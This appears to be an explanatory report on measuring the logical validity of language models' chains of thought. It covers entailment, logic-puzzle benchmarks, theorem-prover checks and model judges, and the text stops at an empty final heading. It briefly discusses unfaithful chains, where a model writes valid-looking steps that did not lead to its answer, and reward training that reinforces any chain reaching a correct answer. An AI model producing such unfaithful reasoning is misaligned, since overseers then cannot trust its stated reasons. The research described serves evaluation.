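# Do reasoning models produce more logically valid chains of thought than general language models, and how can it be measured?

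## What it means for a chain of thought to be logically valid

A language model is a program that writes text by predicting it a small piece at a time. A chain of thought is the text it produces between a question and its final answer. This text looks like an argument, with statements linked by words like "so" that lead to the answer. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) similarly describes reasoning as linked steps that follow from one another and end in a sound conclusion, and reports that scientists have not settled what these models are doing. Researchers can directly test one part of this question by checking whether each step in a chain follows from what came before.

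Developers train a reasoning model specifically to work through a problem at length before answering, usually by reinforcement learning on checkable answers (RLVR, for "reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards"). A general model is an ordinary chat model without this specific training, though it will write a chain of thought when asked, and often without being asked.

This training uses questions whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics problems and coding exercises. In *ReSyn* (2026), the model writes several candidate solutions to a question, and a checker rewards each correct one with 1 and each incorrect one with 0. The model's parameters are then updated to make the rewarded solutions more likely and the others less likely. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, an older method, takes its reward from a learned model of what people prefer. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement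 Learning* (2026) gives automatic checking as one reason why reinforcement learning became central to OpenAI's o1 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 (Guo, Yang and colleagues, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, *Nature*, 2025). *Native Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that because the reward depends on the answer, the training reinforces any chain that reaches a correct one. A correct answer therefore doesn't show whether the steps leading to it are valid.

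By late 2026 the leading models all reason or have a thinking mode. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*, thinking is always on in Claude Fable 5.2, and a request to disable it returns an error. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* lists no "none" setting for reasoning on GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol, but does list one for GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Of the twelve models in Google's *Gemini thinking*, a developer guide that covers models up to Gemini 3.8, eleven think by default. The comparison is therefore now between two modes of one model, or between similar models with different training, since reasoning models no longer have equally strong rivals that only answer directly. A hybrid model with its thinking switched off counts as a general model. A practical problem is that Google's interface returns the thinking in encrypted form with, at most,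 a summary, which can be tidier than the original chain.

### Entailment, and a puzzle about Anne

Researchers use small puzzles like this one as tests. Anne is quiet. All quiet people are kind. All kind people are green. All tall people are green. Is Anne green?

She is, because the premises entail it. Premises entail a conclusion when there is no case in which the premises all hold and the conclusion fails. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logical Consequence* makes "case" precise using models in the logician's sense. Each model is an interpretation that specifies which things exist and which of them are quiet, kind, tall or green. In symbols, $\Gamma \models \varphi$ if and only if every model that makes all the premises $\Gamma$ true also makes the conclusion $\varphi$ true.

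One way to test whether premises entail a conclusion is to look for a counterexample, a case where the premises are true and the conclusion is false. Suppose the conclusion is "Anne is green". If Anne were not green, she could not be kind, since all kind people are green, and if she were not kind, she could not be quiet. But she is quiet, so she must be green. For "Anne is tall", a counterexample is a world that contains only Anne, who is quiet, kind, green and short. All four premises are true in that world (the rule about tall people holds because nobody is tall), but Anne is not tall. This one counterexample is enough to show that the premises do not entail that she is tall. The other way to test a conclusion is to look for a proof, a series of small steps that each apply an accepted rule. For many systems of logic, the two methods provably agree.

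A step is valid if it must be true whenever the statements it rests on are true, even if those statements are actually false. "All antibiotics kill viruses; amoxicillin is an antibiotic; so amoxicillin kills viruses" is valid, although its first premise and its conclusion are false. A sound argument is valid and has true premises. In the Anne puzzle, the premises are true by stipulation, so a valid argument is sound if it uses only those premises. The premises that a doctor or lawyer reasons from may be false.

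People have trouble separating validity from believability, and language models seem to as well. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) examines this confusion by asking models to judge the two separately.

This definition has two limits that matter when grading real text. First, much good reasoning is inductive, which means the premises make the conclusion likely but don't guarantee it. If every swan seen so far was white, it is reasonable to infer that the next one will be white, but the step is not valid. Second, some steps hold only because of what the words mean. If Peter is Greg's mother's brother's son, then Peter is Greg's cousin, but a checker that tests only the form of the sentences will reject this step until someone adds the definition of "cousin" as a premise. Puzzles like Anne's avoid both problems by stating every rule outright.

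### Four chains that all answer "yes"

Each of these chains gives the right answer to the puzzle.

- (a) Anne is quiet, and all quiet people are kind, so Anne is kind. All kind people are green, so Anne is green. Yes.
- (b) Anne is tall. All tall people are green, so Anne is green. Yes.
- (c) All kind people are green, so Anne is kind, so Anne is green. Yes.
- (d) Anne is quiet, all quiet people are kind and all kind people are green, so Anne is green. Yes.

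Every step in chain (a) is valid. Chain (b) validly infers "Anne is green" from "Anne is tall", but it invents the fact that Anne is tall, which the premises neither support nor rule out. In *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces*, a survey of how researchers grade chains, Lee and Hockenmaier (2025) use "groundedness" for whether a step is true to the information in the question and "validity" for the inference itself. They would therefore classify the invented fact as a failure of groundedness. They also found that the papers they surveyed disagree about what "valid" means. Some require earlier statements to entail the step, while others require only that the step not contradict them. The weaker standard accepts "Anne is tall" because nothing in the puzzle contradicts it.

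Chain (c) is harder to classify. "Anne is kind" follows from the puzzle's premises because she is quiet, but the chain gives a different reason, that all kind people are green. That reason doesn't settle whether Anne is kind, since it would be true even if nobody were kind. A checker will pass this step if it tests whether "Anne is kind" follows from the puzzle as a whole, but fail it if it tests whether the statement follows from the reason given. The second, stricter test fits the definition of a valid step better, because the definition refers to the statements that the step rests on. Much automatic checking uses the first test because it is easier to automate.

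Chain (d) cites all the right premises but skips "Anne is kind", which is a valid jump. *Language Models Are Greedy Reasoners* (Saparov and He, 2022), an early attempt to check chains of thought by formal logic, calls a step "non-atomic" if it follows from what came before but takes more than one application of a rule to derive. Chain (d) is incomplete, because a complete chain writes out every intermediate conclusion. (Logicians also use "completeness" for a different property, which belongs to whole proof systems.) How much needs writing out is partly a matter of taste. Lee and Hockenmaier mention a science dataset for which one team of annotators marked "A part of something is present in that something" as a necessary step and another team did not. Mathematicians often skip steps, and a skipped step is not itself an error, though it can make one harder to spot.

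| Chain | Right answer | Every statement follows from the puzzle | Every step follows from the reasons given | Every intermediate step written out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) valid | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| (b) invents "Anne is tall" | yes | no | no | no |
| (c) wrong reason for "Anne is kind" | yes | yes | no | no |
| (d) skips "Anne is kind" | yes | yes | yes | no |

Judging a whole chain requires a rule for combining the verdicts on its steps. The strict measure is all-steps validity, the share of chains in which every step is valid. Long chains are less likely to pass. If each step independently has a 99% chance of being valid, a five-step chain is valid throughout 95% of the time and a hundred-step chain only 37% of the time. The result also depends on how graders divide a chain into steps, often by sentence or blank line. Saparov and He use a looser rule, accepting a proof if some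 path of valid steps leads from the premises to the conclusion, even if there are invalid steps outside that path. The choice of rule matters for reasoning models because their long chains can include false starts. "Suppose Anne is tall. No, nothing supports that" contains no invalid inference, but a careless grader could mark the supposition as an invented fact.

Faithfulness is a separate property. A chain of thought is faithful if it reflects what actually led the model to its answer. If a model settles on "yes" because puzzles of this shape usually have that answer, and then writes out chain (a), the chain is valid but unfaithful. Chain (c) is invalid, but it could be faithful if it accurately records a muddled process. Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction in *Measuring AI Reasoning* and suggest testing faithfulness by changing a step that ought to matter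 and seeing whether the answer changes. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) reports a version of this test that removes steps. In general models, fewer than 18% of the steps proved necessary to the answer. For o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, the figure was 88% on a set of school arithmetic problems. These figures do not measure validity, because an answer can depend heavily on a step that does not follow. Some authors confusingly call a step "faithful" when it agrees with the question and the earlier steps, which is closer to groundedness and validity.

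### What answer accuracy hides

Most benchmarks report answer accuracy, the share of questions whose final answer is right. All four Anne chains get full marks. To see how much this can conceal, take a model that answers yes-or-no questions. In 40% of its chains every step is valid, and those chains always end in the right answer. The other 60% contain an invalid step somewhere, and their answers are right half the time, as if by coin toss. Accuracy is then

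$$0.40 + 0.60 \times 0.5 = 0.70,$$

and of that 70%, 30 points come from invalid chains. So 43% of the right answers (0.30 / 0.70) rest on invalid reasoning, and nobody who looks only at the score can tell.

More generally, if $v$ is the share of valid chains and $g$ is the rate at which invalid chains reach the right answer anyway, accuracy is $v + (1 - v)g$. Measuring accuracy alone does not determine $v$ or $g$. Suppose the next version of the model scores 80%. The share of valid chains may have risen from 40% to 60% while $g$ stayed at a half, or $v$ may have stayed at 40% while $g$ rose from a half to two-thirds because the model became better at recognising what the answer to such a question tends to be. Only in the first case would the model be producing valid chains more often.

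The numbers in that example are made up, but the pattern also appears in real solutions. *ProcessBench* (2024) examined model-written solutions to competition mathematics that had reached the correct final answer. It found an erroneous step in 32.2% of those for OlympiadBench, a set of olympiad problems, and in 51.8% of those for the harder Omni-MATH. Guessing is unlikely to work on such problems, so the models must have reached the answer another way, perhaps by recognising the problem or by making slips that did not affect the result. The models date from 2024, and an "erroneous step" includes plain miscalculation, so the figures are weak evidence about today's systems. They do show that $g$ can be well above zero even where guessing seems unlikely to work.

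The gap is not always large, though. Saparov and He found that answer accuracy tracked the share of correct proofs fairly well in GPT-3 and its successor InstructGPT, as long as proofs were allowed to skip steps. They had added distracting sentences to their questions to block shortcuts. Accuracy seems to be a less reliable guide when a model can easily reach the answer without working through the steps, which depends on the questions as much as on the model.

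Conversely, a response with a wrong answer may contain valid steps, as *VeriLogic* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out. A chain that correctly derives "Anne is kind" but then stops and answers "cannot tell" scores zero for accuracy.

Researchers interpret the rise of reasoning models in three ways. Some think these models argue more validly, which partly explains their better answers. Others think the answers are what has mainly improved, and that the steps leading to them have improved much less than the scores suggest. A third group thinks the written steps should not be read as an argument at all. *On the Notion that Language Models Reason* (2025) supports this view by arguing that the standard definitions of reasoning do not fit the computations these models carry out.

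## The logic puzzles used as tests: ProofWriter, PrOntoQA, FOLIO and others

Much of the evidence for and against these views comes from puzzles like the one about Anne, because a grader can work out exactly what follows from their premises. Researchers often reuse the same few collections, and how each was made affects what a score on it means.

### Puzzles that a program writes

The oldest of these collections, RuleTaker, comes from the Allen Institute for AI. Clark, Tafjord and Richardson (2020) trained language models to reason from facts and rules in English in *Transformers as Soft Reasoners over Language*. A program generates the facts and rules in a formal language, computes what follows from them, and uses templates to turn them all into English sentences. After training on such puzzles, the models answered new ones with up to 99% accuracy, but they gave only "true" or "false" as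 answers. In *ProofWriter*, Tafjord, Dalvi Mishra and Clark (2020) trained a model to write out the proof as well, and the puzzles they released with it are also called ProofWriter. One of them, slightly shortened, reads as follows.

Charlie is blue. Charlie is big. Blue people are kind. Kind people are young. Anyone who is big and young is quiet. Is Charlie quiet?

The answer is yes. Charlie is kind and therefore young, and being both big and young makes Charlie quiet. This takes three rule applications, so the question has a proof depth of 3. ProofWriter has five sets of 100,000 questions, with maximum depths of 0 (the answer is already among the stated facts), 1, 2, 3 and 5. It includes every possible proof of each provable answer, and some questions in the deepest set have more than 3,000 proofs. The full list helps with grading, because a model may reason correctly in a way that differs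 from a single reference proof.

### Open and closed worlds

The same puzzle also contains the fact that Erin is young and the rule that anyone who is young and not kind is big. The answer to whether Erin is quiet depends on how one treats missing information, because none of these sentences establishes whether she is kind.

Under the closed-world assumption, any statement without a proof is false. Erin is therefore not kind, which makes Erin big, and someone big and young is quiet. Under the open-world assumption, a statement with neither a proof nor a disproof is "unknown". Erin may or may not be kind, so it is unknown whether Erin is big or quiet. ProofWriter has a version for each assumption, with two possible answers in the closed-world version and three in the open-world version.

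Only the open-world answer agrees with the definition of entailment. The premises can all be true while Erin is young, kind, small and noisy, so they do not entail that Erin is quiet. An extra premise can also undo a closed-world conclusion, which cannot happen to a valid inference. For example, adding "Erin is kind" removes the reason for thinking that Erin is big. A chain such as "nothing makes Erin kind, so Erin is not kind" is therefore correct by closed-world rules but invalid in first-order logic, the formal language of "all", "some", "and", "or", "not" and "if" that many automatic checkers use. A grader has to know which convention the model was following.

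Some researchers use open-world puzzles but leave out the questions whose answer is "unknown". *Beyond Correctness* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2025), which ran the chains of ten models through a theorem prover (a program that searches for formal proofs), did this for two of its three collections. Leaving those questions out makes it easier to guess correctly. The yes-or-no model described earlier, with 40% valid chains and coin-toss answers for the rest, scored 70%. With three equally likely answers, it would score 60% with the same reasoning. In the test portion of *FOLIO* (Schoelkopf, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), a hand-written collection, 87 conclusions are true, 78 are false and 61 are unknown, so a model that always answers "true" scores 38.5%. Without the unknown ones, it would score 52.7%.

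Leaving them out also removes the only questions that test whether a model can tell when the premises neither prove nor disprove a statement. Zheng and colleagues noticed that models often answer "false" when they are unsure, and on a two-answer test that answer will sometimes be correct.

### Why some puzzles are about wumpuses

A puzzle about cats has a different weakness, because a model that has read a great deal about cats can answer it without using the premises. One example comes from PrOntoQA, the collection that Saparov and He built at New York University for their 2022 study: each cat is a carnivore, every carnivore is not herbivorous, Fae is a cat; true or false, Fae is not herbivorous? The correct answer is "true".

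PrOntoQA comes in three versions. The rules agree with the real world in the first, contradict it in the second, and describe made-up things such as "wumpuses" and "gorpuses" in the third. For example, if every wumpus is a gorpus and Sally is a wumpus, then Sally is a gorpus, which a model can't recall from its training text. Comparing a model's results on the three versions gives some idea of how much it relies on what it learned in training.

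The program behind PrOntoQA generates a chain of three to ten concepts, each a subtype of the next (cat, carnivore, mammal and so on). It picks a starting concept and moves up the chain by as many steps as the experimenter wants, usually one, three or five. Every step uses modus ponens. For example, "all cats are carnivores" and "Fae is a cat" together imply "Fae is a carnivore". The answer is true or false with equal probability, and each question has exactly one proof, which the program supplies. Anyone can run the program to make more questions, so their number isn't fixed.

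In 2022 Saparov and He tested GPT-3 and InstructGPT on these puzzles and found that the individual steps were mostly valid, even in the fictional and false worlds. The models were much worse at choosing which step to take. From "Fae is a carnivore", for example, a chain can go to "Fae is not herbivorous", which answers the question, or to "Fae is a mammal", which is equally valid but leads to irrelevant facts about vertebrates and animals. The models sometimes chose the irrelevant step, and then often failed to complete the proof and gave a wrong answer. They made this mistake less often when the rules matched the real world. Showing them examples of a systematic search, in which a proof backtracks from dead ends, did not remove the problem.

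That result is now dated, but it shows a weakness of all-steps validity as a measure. A chain that goes from mammals to vertebrates to animals can be valid at every step and still prove nothing about the question. A grader also has to check that the steps lead to an answer. Reasoning models might do better here, since their long working leaves room to try a path and abandon it, but a study of GPT-3 can't show whether they do.

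Two collections from 2023 add kinds of inference other than modus ponens. One is PrOntoQA-OOD, by Saparov and colleagues. OOD stands for "out of distribution", meaning that the test questions can differ in kind from the worked examples in the prompt. It uses six kinds of rule. For example, if Alex is a gorpus or a sterpus, and everything of either kind is a numpus, then Alex is a numpus. Each question comes with a reference chain. According to Zheng and colleagues, however, all the conclusions are true, so a model that always answered "true" would get full marks. Answer accuracy therefore means very little, and only the chains are worth grading.

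The other collection is FLD, short for Formal Logic Deduction, which Morishita, Morio and colleagues (2023) describe in *Learning Deductive Reasoning from Synthetic Corpus based on Formal Logic*. They thought earlier choices of rules were limited or arbitrary, and took theirs from formal logic, where a small set of basic rules can be combined to give all the others. To give an invented example of this kind of reasoning, if the lamp is red it is heavy, and if the lamp is red it is not heavy, so the lamp is not red. Each version of FLD has 30,000 problems with proofs up to eight levels deep, and the versions differ in one feature at a time, such as the number of irrelevant sentences. Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026) point out in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* that in practice FLD covers less of logic than its design allows. Its sentences give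 properties to single things and hardly ever nest "all" and "some", as "everyone knows someone" does.

### Puzzles that people write

These puzzles use unnatural language. RuleTaker and ProofWriter have a vocabulary of 101 words, while FOLIO, which a group based mainly at Yale wrote by hand, has 4,351.

Computer science students and researchers spent 980 hours writing FOLIO. For 304 of the 487 stories, they opened random Wikipedia pages and made up a set of premises on each page's topic. For the other 183, they filled in logical templates built by chaining syllogisms together. Each story has one or more conclusions, 1,430 in all, labelled true, false or unknown. Most conclusions need between zero and seven steps of reasoning, and four is the most common number. In one story, there are six types of wild turkey, and Tom is a wild turkey that does not belong to any of the first five. "Tom is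 an Ocellated wild turkey" is true because Ocellated is the sixth type. "Joey is a wild turkey" is unknown because Joey does not appear in the story.

Every sentence in FOLIO has a first-order logic translation, but the dataset has no written proofs. For *P-FOLIO* (Yu, Han and colleagues, 2024), six annotators with training in logic wrote them. For each step, they had to cite one or two earlier statements and name the rule they used. Short proofs took about five minutes on average, and those with six or more steps took about an hour. The longest proof has 20 steps.

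| Collection | Written by | Possible answers | Size | Proof depth | Reference proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter, with RuleTaker | program | true, false; "unknown" in the open-world version | 500,000 questions | 0–5 | all possible proofs |
| PrOntoQA | program | true, false | no fixed size | usually 1, 3 or 5 | one |
| PrOntoQA-OOD | program | true only | no fixed size | up to 4 in the study by Zheng and colleagues | one |
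| FLD | program | proved, disproved, unknown | 30,000 per version | up to 8 | yes |
| FOLIO | people | true, false, unknown | 1,430 conclusions | mostly 0–7 | none, only formulas |
| P-FOLIO | people | as FOLIO | 1,430 proofs by its authors' count | 0–20 steps | one |

FOLIO's natural language makes it a better stand-in for ordinary argument, but also much harder to check. When Zheng and colleagues put the models' chains through their theorem prover, the procedure failed on about 1% of those from the two synthetic collections and on 32% of those from FOLIO. Part of the difficulty is unstated background knowledge, as in the earlier "cousin" example. FOLIO includes added premises to fill such gaps, for instance that if one place is in a second and the second is in a third, then the first is in the third, but some are still missing. A model that correctly supplies a missing fact can therefore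 lose marks for inventing a premise.

### Mistakes in the answer key

FOLIO also contains errors. In item folio-train-34-99, the formula for the fourth premise makes every professional with a high win ratio a member of the "Big3". Zheng and colleagues judge that formula to be wrong and think it may be why the label is wrong too. They list six more items with similar problems: 63-186, 167-479, 167-480, 302-746, 470-1359 and 470-1360. A wrong formula could lead to a wrong label because FOLIO's makers checked their labels by running the formulas through an inference engine.

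Those seven turned up during a manual inspection of failures. Brunello, Curaba and colleagues (2026) give a better estimate of how common such errors are in *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS*, for which they checked the whole validation portion by hand. They found wrong formulas in 42.5% of entries and corrected 17 labels, or 8.4%. The label errors matter more for answer accuracy. If 8.4% of the labels are wrong, a perfect reasoner scores about 92%, and a model that scores higher must be agreeing with some of the mistakes. The test portion may be cleaner. Human experts matched 96% of its labels in the original study, though they may have shared some of the FOLIO authors' misreadings.

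The wrong formulas can lower a model's score when researchers use them to grade its translations into logic. Brunello and colleagues graded three models against the original formulas and then against their own corrected versions, and measured accuracy rose by 11 to 23 percentage points. The strongest of the three, Gemma 4 31B, gained the most, going from 51% to 74%, because some of its correct translations had been marked wrong.

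Human proofs also contain errors. The proof that Yu and colleagues feature is about the LaLaurie House, which is either a creepy haunted house or a terrifying Halloween building. One step concludes that the house "is not a skyscraper or is a terrifying Halloween building". This depends on the earlier result that no creepy haunted house is a skyscraper, but the step cites the result about terrifying buildings instead, and the next step makes the opposite mistake. Both conclusions follow from the puzzle but not from the reasons given, which is the same fault as in chain (c) about Anne.

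*Verifying Human-Written Reasoning References* (Ansari and Liza, 2026) found that such mismatches are common. P-FOLIO has written steps for only 871 problems, nearly all with true or false answers, because an "unknown" conclusion has no proof or disproof to write down. Excluding problems with unusable formulas left 386 proofs. A model translated each step into logic, and a solver tested whether it followed from the statements it cited. Of 1,305 steps tested, 230 did not. But 191 of those did follow from the puzzle's premises taken together, so the usual fault was an incomplete or mistaken citation.

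That left 39 steps, of which Ansari and Liza attributed 21 to human reasoning errors, 11 to bad translation and 7 to errors in the dataset. In one of the human errors, the premise is that a Harry Styles song is not both classical music that Max listens to and from the 12th century. The annotator concluded that it is neither. That does not follow, because it could be one without the other.

Only 202 of the 386 proofs (52%) passed every check. Many failures were clerical or came from the translation, so this figure does not measure how well people reason. It is still a useful comparison for anyone grading models, because trained people who tried to write careful proofs and checked each other's work would do badly on a test that requires every step to follow from its stated reasons. When a model's chain differs from a human reference, the reference may be wrong.

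### Tests that ask for the proof itself

The older collections were hard for GPT-4, the leading model of 2023, which solved only about half of FLD's problems in tests by Morishita and colleagues and scored 64% on FOLIO with eight worked examples in the prompt. In May 2026 Arkoudas and Batzoglou rated RuleTaker, ProofWriter, PrOntoQA, FLD and FOLIO all as highly saturated, meaning roughly that too many models now do well for the scores to separate them. A small difference between two current models on one of these sets is therefore weak evidence that one reasons better than the other. The rating does not imply perfect scores, since they also gave it to a mathematics collection on which OpenAI's o3-mini had scored above 80%.

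Their replacement, ProofGrid, has 15 tasks. In some, the model writes a proof, and in others it checks one, restores its hidden parts or fills a gap in it. The problems use letters instead of words like "cat" or "wumpus". For example, the model might have to prove F from two premises: B is true, and either E is both true and false or B implies F. E can't be both true and false, so B implies F, and since B is true, so is F. The model writes in a small formal language that the prompt explains in full, and a program checks the result line by line. This avoids having to translate English into logic, which is the main source of error in grading FOLIO. The hardest problems need more than 100 steps.

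Arkoudas and Batzoglou tested 24 models and scored the proofs with two checkers. The strict checker rejected any departure from the language's rules. The lenient one repaired small slips, such as a missing bracket or a mix-up between the two halves of an "and" statement, but still rejected conclusions that did not follow. These are some of the results on the basic proof-writing task, as of May 2026.

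| Model | Lenient checker | Strict checker |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 99% | 93% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 92% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98% | 84% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 (reasoning) | 60% | 21% |
| DeepSeek-V3 (general) | 33% | 21% |
| GPT-4o (general) | 15% | 10% |

DeepSeek's reasoning model writes nearly twice as many acceptable proofs as its general model when small slips are forgiven, but this lead disappears under the strict checker. The reasoning model seems to have been better at finding an argument but no better at writing it in an unfamiliar notation. Whether it comes out ahead therefore depends on which of these skills a researcher counts as "logical validity."

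The top models had nearly solved this basic task, but no model at the time could solve the hardest tasks in ProofGrid. Several generations of models have appeared since, so that may no longer hold. Models often wrote proofs containing a faulty inference that they rejected when Arkoudas and Batzoglou showed it to them on its own, so they could recognise the error but did not use that ability when writing proofs. Similarly, models checked proofs well when they only had to guess whether a proof was correct, but did much worse when they had to justify the verdict.

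ProofGrid grades the proof a model submits as its answer, not its chain of thought. A model could reason confusedly at length and still submit a valid proof, or reason well and make errors when writing the proof up. The test shows what a model can do when validity is the explicit goal, which is probably an upper bound on how carefully it argues when asked only for the answer to a puzzle.

*ProofGap* (2026) applies the same idea to real mathematics. It turns the individual steps of textbook solutions to 3,015 exercises in mathematical analysis into 26,116 small statements, each of which a model must prove in a form that a machine can check. A model that fails one of these has failed at a particular step of an argument that a human author considered complete. The drawback is that prior knowledge can again affect the results, since a model that has read many analysis textbooks may recall a proof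 that it could not have worked out.

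## How the steps are checked: theorem provers, model judges and human graders

Chains of thought are written in ordinary prose, unlike the formal proofs in ProofGrid, so a grader has to work out what each sentence claims before deciding whether it follows. Researchers use theorem provers, other language models or people as graders. These graders make different mistakes, and the rules for counting steps can change a result as much as the choice of grader does.

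### Putting the Anne puzzle through a theorem prover

The first task is to split the chain into steps. Chain (a) about Anne has two, "Anne is kind" and "Anne is green". A language model then translates the premises and the steps into first-order logic. With $a$ for Anne and $Q$, $K$, $G$ and $T$ for quiet, kind, green and tall, the puzzle's four premises become

$$Q(a), \quad \forall x\,(Q(x)\to K(x)), \quad \forall x\,(K(x)\to G(x)), \quad \forall x\,(T(x)\to G(x)).$$

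The second formula reads "for every $x$, if $x$ is quiet, then $x$ is kind".

To test "Anne is kind", the prover adds the opposite, $\neg K(a)$, to the premises and looks for a contradiction. It finds one, because Anne is quiet and the rule about quiet people implies that she is kind, so the step follows. For "Anne is tall", the prover adds $\neg T(a)$ and finds no contradiction, so the premises do not entail the step. Adding $T(a)$ produces no contradiction either, so the premises leave open whether she is tall. Zheng and colleagues also had their prover test both a step and its negation.

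The prover's verdict depends on whether it starts from the original premises alone, the original premises plus the chain's earlier steps, or only the reason the chain gives for the step. The table shows the results of these tests for chains (b) and (c), with one extra step added to (b).

| Step | From the original premises | From the premises and earlier steps | From the stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
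| (b) "Anne is tall" | fails | fails | fails (no reason given) |
| (b) "Anne is tall and all tall people are green, so Anne is green" | passes | passes | passes |
| (b), extended: "Anne is tall, so somebody is tall" | fails | passes | passes |
| (c) "All kind people are green, so Anne is kind" | passes | passes | fails |

Counting earlier steps as premises avoids penalizing later inferences for an earlier mistake, but it lets one invented fact support any number of them. If an early step contradicts the puzzle ("Anne is not kind"), every later step passes, because contradictory premises entail everything. Checking whether each step follows from its stated reason avoids both problems, but the grader must know which statements the step relies on. This is often unclear from the chain, so the grader has to guess.

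### FoVer, a working system

*FoVer* (Pei, Du and Jin, 2025) describes a system that runs this kind of check on ordinary text. A language model writes the text's claims, definitions and conclusions as formulas in a short Python program. The model may also add "common knowledge", meaning unstated assumptions that the conclusion appears to need, such as the definition of "cousin" in the earlier example.

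The theorem prover Z3 then checks the program and stops with an error if the claims contradict one another. The system discards any definition that causes a contradiction, but stops if a piece of common knowledge causes one. It also rejects any program that lists the conclusion as a definition or as common knowledge, although this never happened in the experiments. Finally, Z3 tests each conclusion and its negation, and reports whether the conclusion is true, false or undetermined.

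Pei and colleagues tested the system on 200 questions from ProofWriter, 203 from FOLIO and 240 model-written answers from REVEAL, where people have labelled the reasoning as logically correct or not. Half of the REVEAL answers are to MuSiQue questions, which ask for specific facts, and half are to StrategyQA questions, which are vaguer. The table gives the results with GPT-4o as the translator and common knowledge allowed. A translation that failed to run counted as a wrong answer.

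| Collection | GPT-4o alone | GPT-4o with the prover | Translations that ran | Accuracy when they ran |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter | 43.5% | 89.5% | 91.0% | 98.4% |
| FOLIO | 72.4% | 70.9% | 96.1% | 73.8% |
| REVEAL, MuSiQue questions | 55.0% | 74.2% | 80.8% | 91.8% |
| REVEAL, StrategyQA questions | 79.2% | 59.2% | 71.7% | 82.6% |

The prover helped a great deal on ProofWriter, whose sentences come from templates, but not at all on FOLIO, whose sentences were written by people. It did worse than GPT-4o alone on the StrategyQA answers, mainly because more than a quarter of the translations did not run. The results with Claude 3.5 Sonnet were much the same. Current models probably write fewer broken programs than these two from 2024, but a program that runs can still be a wrong translation.

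Letting the translator add common knowledge raised accuracy from 67.8% to 82.6% on the StrategyQA translations that ran. On ProofWriter it caused more translations to fail, because the added facts clashed with the puzzles' rules, which often contradict the real world. An assumption that fills a gap in an incomplete argument can also make a bad argument pass. If the translator added "all quiet people are tall" to the Anne puzzle, the invented fact in chain (b) would pass, and the ban on copying the conclusion would not prevent this.

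The system also exposed mistakes in ProofWriter's answer key. Some questions marked "unknown" have a definite answer, apparently because the program that wrote the puzzles applied rules only forwards. If all kind people are green and Bob is not green, then Bob is not kind, but a program that only works forwards never reaches that conclusion. When Pei and colleagues accepted a definite answer to questions marked "unknown", accuracy on the translations that ran rose to 100%. About a fifth of the rule sets contained at least one such question, so a model that reasons correctly can be marked wrong.

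### How one wrong arrow creates and hides errors

Suppose the translator turns "all kind people are green" around:

$$\forall x\,(G(x)\to K(x)) \quad \text{instead of} \quad \forall x\,(K(x)\to G(x)).$$

The prover now rejects the valid step "Anne is kind, so Anne is green", because the reversed rule doesn't imply that kind people are green. Suppose the puzzle also mentions that Bob is green, and a chain concludes that Bob is kind. This step is invalid, since Bob could be green because he is tall, but the prover accepts it because of the same reversed rule.

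*Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (2026) lists this reversal among common mistranslations. Another is writing "and" for "if", which turns the rule into "everyone is kind and green" and makes "Anne is green" true without any argument. Writing "some" for "all" makes the rule too weak to support valid steps.

Such errors are hard to catch because the formulas are grammatical. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of methods for checking the plans of AI agents, found that when models translate into a logic for statements about time, more than 90% of their formulas are well-formed. But it found no study in which fewer than 10% of formulas had the wrong meaning on open-ended tasks. If each formula independently has a 10% chance of being wrong, all five formulas in a five-formula check will be right only 59% of the time. Zheng and colleagues had their translator try again when the prover's result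 contradicted the answer key, but that only works for questions with known answers.

Stricter provers do not remove the problem. *Grading the Graders* (2026) notes that even in the most rigorous scheme it surveyed, which checks each step in the proof language Lean, a language model writes the statements that Lean checks. If the model lists positive and negative numbers as cases but omits zero, Lean can still confirm the result for each listed case.

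### Model judges

A model judge reads the prose directly, without a translation into formal logic, and writes a verdict. It is usually also given the question and grading instructions. This method works on any subject and costs little, but the verdict isn't guaranteed to be right. Nwadike and colleagues therefore recommend mechanical checks where possible, and treat the verdict of a judge working from a rubric as weaker evidence.

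Researchers usually validate a judge by comparing its verdicts with human labels on a sample. For *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026), two people and a judge labelled the same 100 chains. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, agreement was 0.94 between the judge and each person and 0.96 between the two people. But the task was easy, because they only had to decide whether the model mostly tried to solve the problem or concluded that it had no solution. High agreement on this task does not show that the same judge can find an invalid step.

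Finding invalid steps is harder, and the difficulty depends on which kind of model wrote the solution. In *OPV*, Wu, Kong and colleagues (2025) tested open-weight judges (models whose parameters anyone can download) on ProcessBench, the model-written mathematics solutions described earlier. Most of the judges that were reasoning models scored above 90 out of 100 at telling flawed solutions from flawless ones. Wu and colleagues think this is because ProcessBench's solutions come from general models, which make more elementary mistakes. On a new collection of solutions from reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1-0528's score fell from 94 to 74, mostly because it accepted solutions that contained errors. It correctly identified the step containing the first error, or reported that there was none, in only 57% of cases. A judge that looks reliable on general models may therefore miss more of a reasoning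 model's mistakes, which would bias any comparison between the two.

Judges can also be too strict. When Pei and colleagues asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to judge reasoning directly, both often rejected correct arguments, in some cases because they confused logical correctness with factual truth. *Beyond the Answer Key* (2026) tested judges on solutions to linear equations, where every step has an exact label. Models that did well on standard solutions often failed on valid but unusual ones, especially when they had to locate the first invalid step. Majority voting over several verdicts sometimes worsened the results, because it amplifies the judge's consistent mistakes.

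### Right answers, bad reasons

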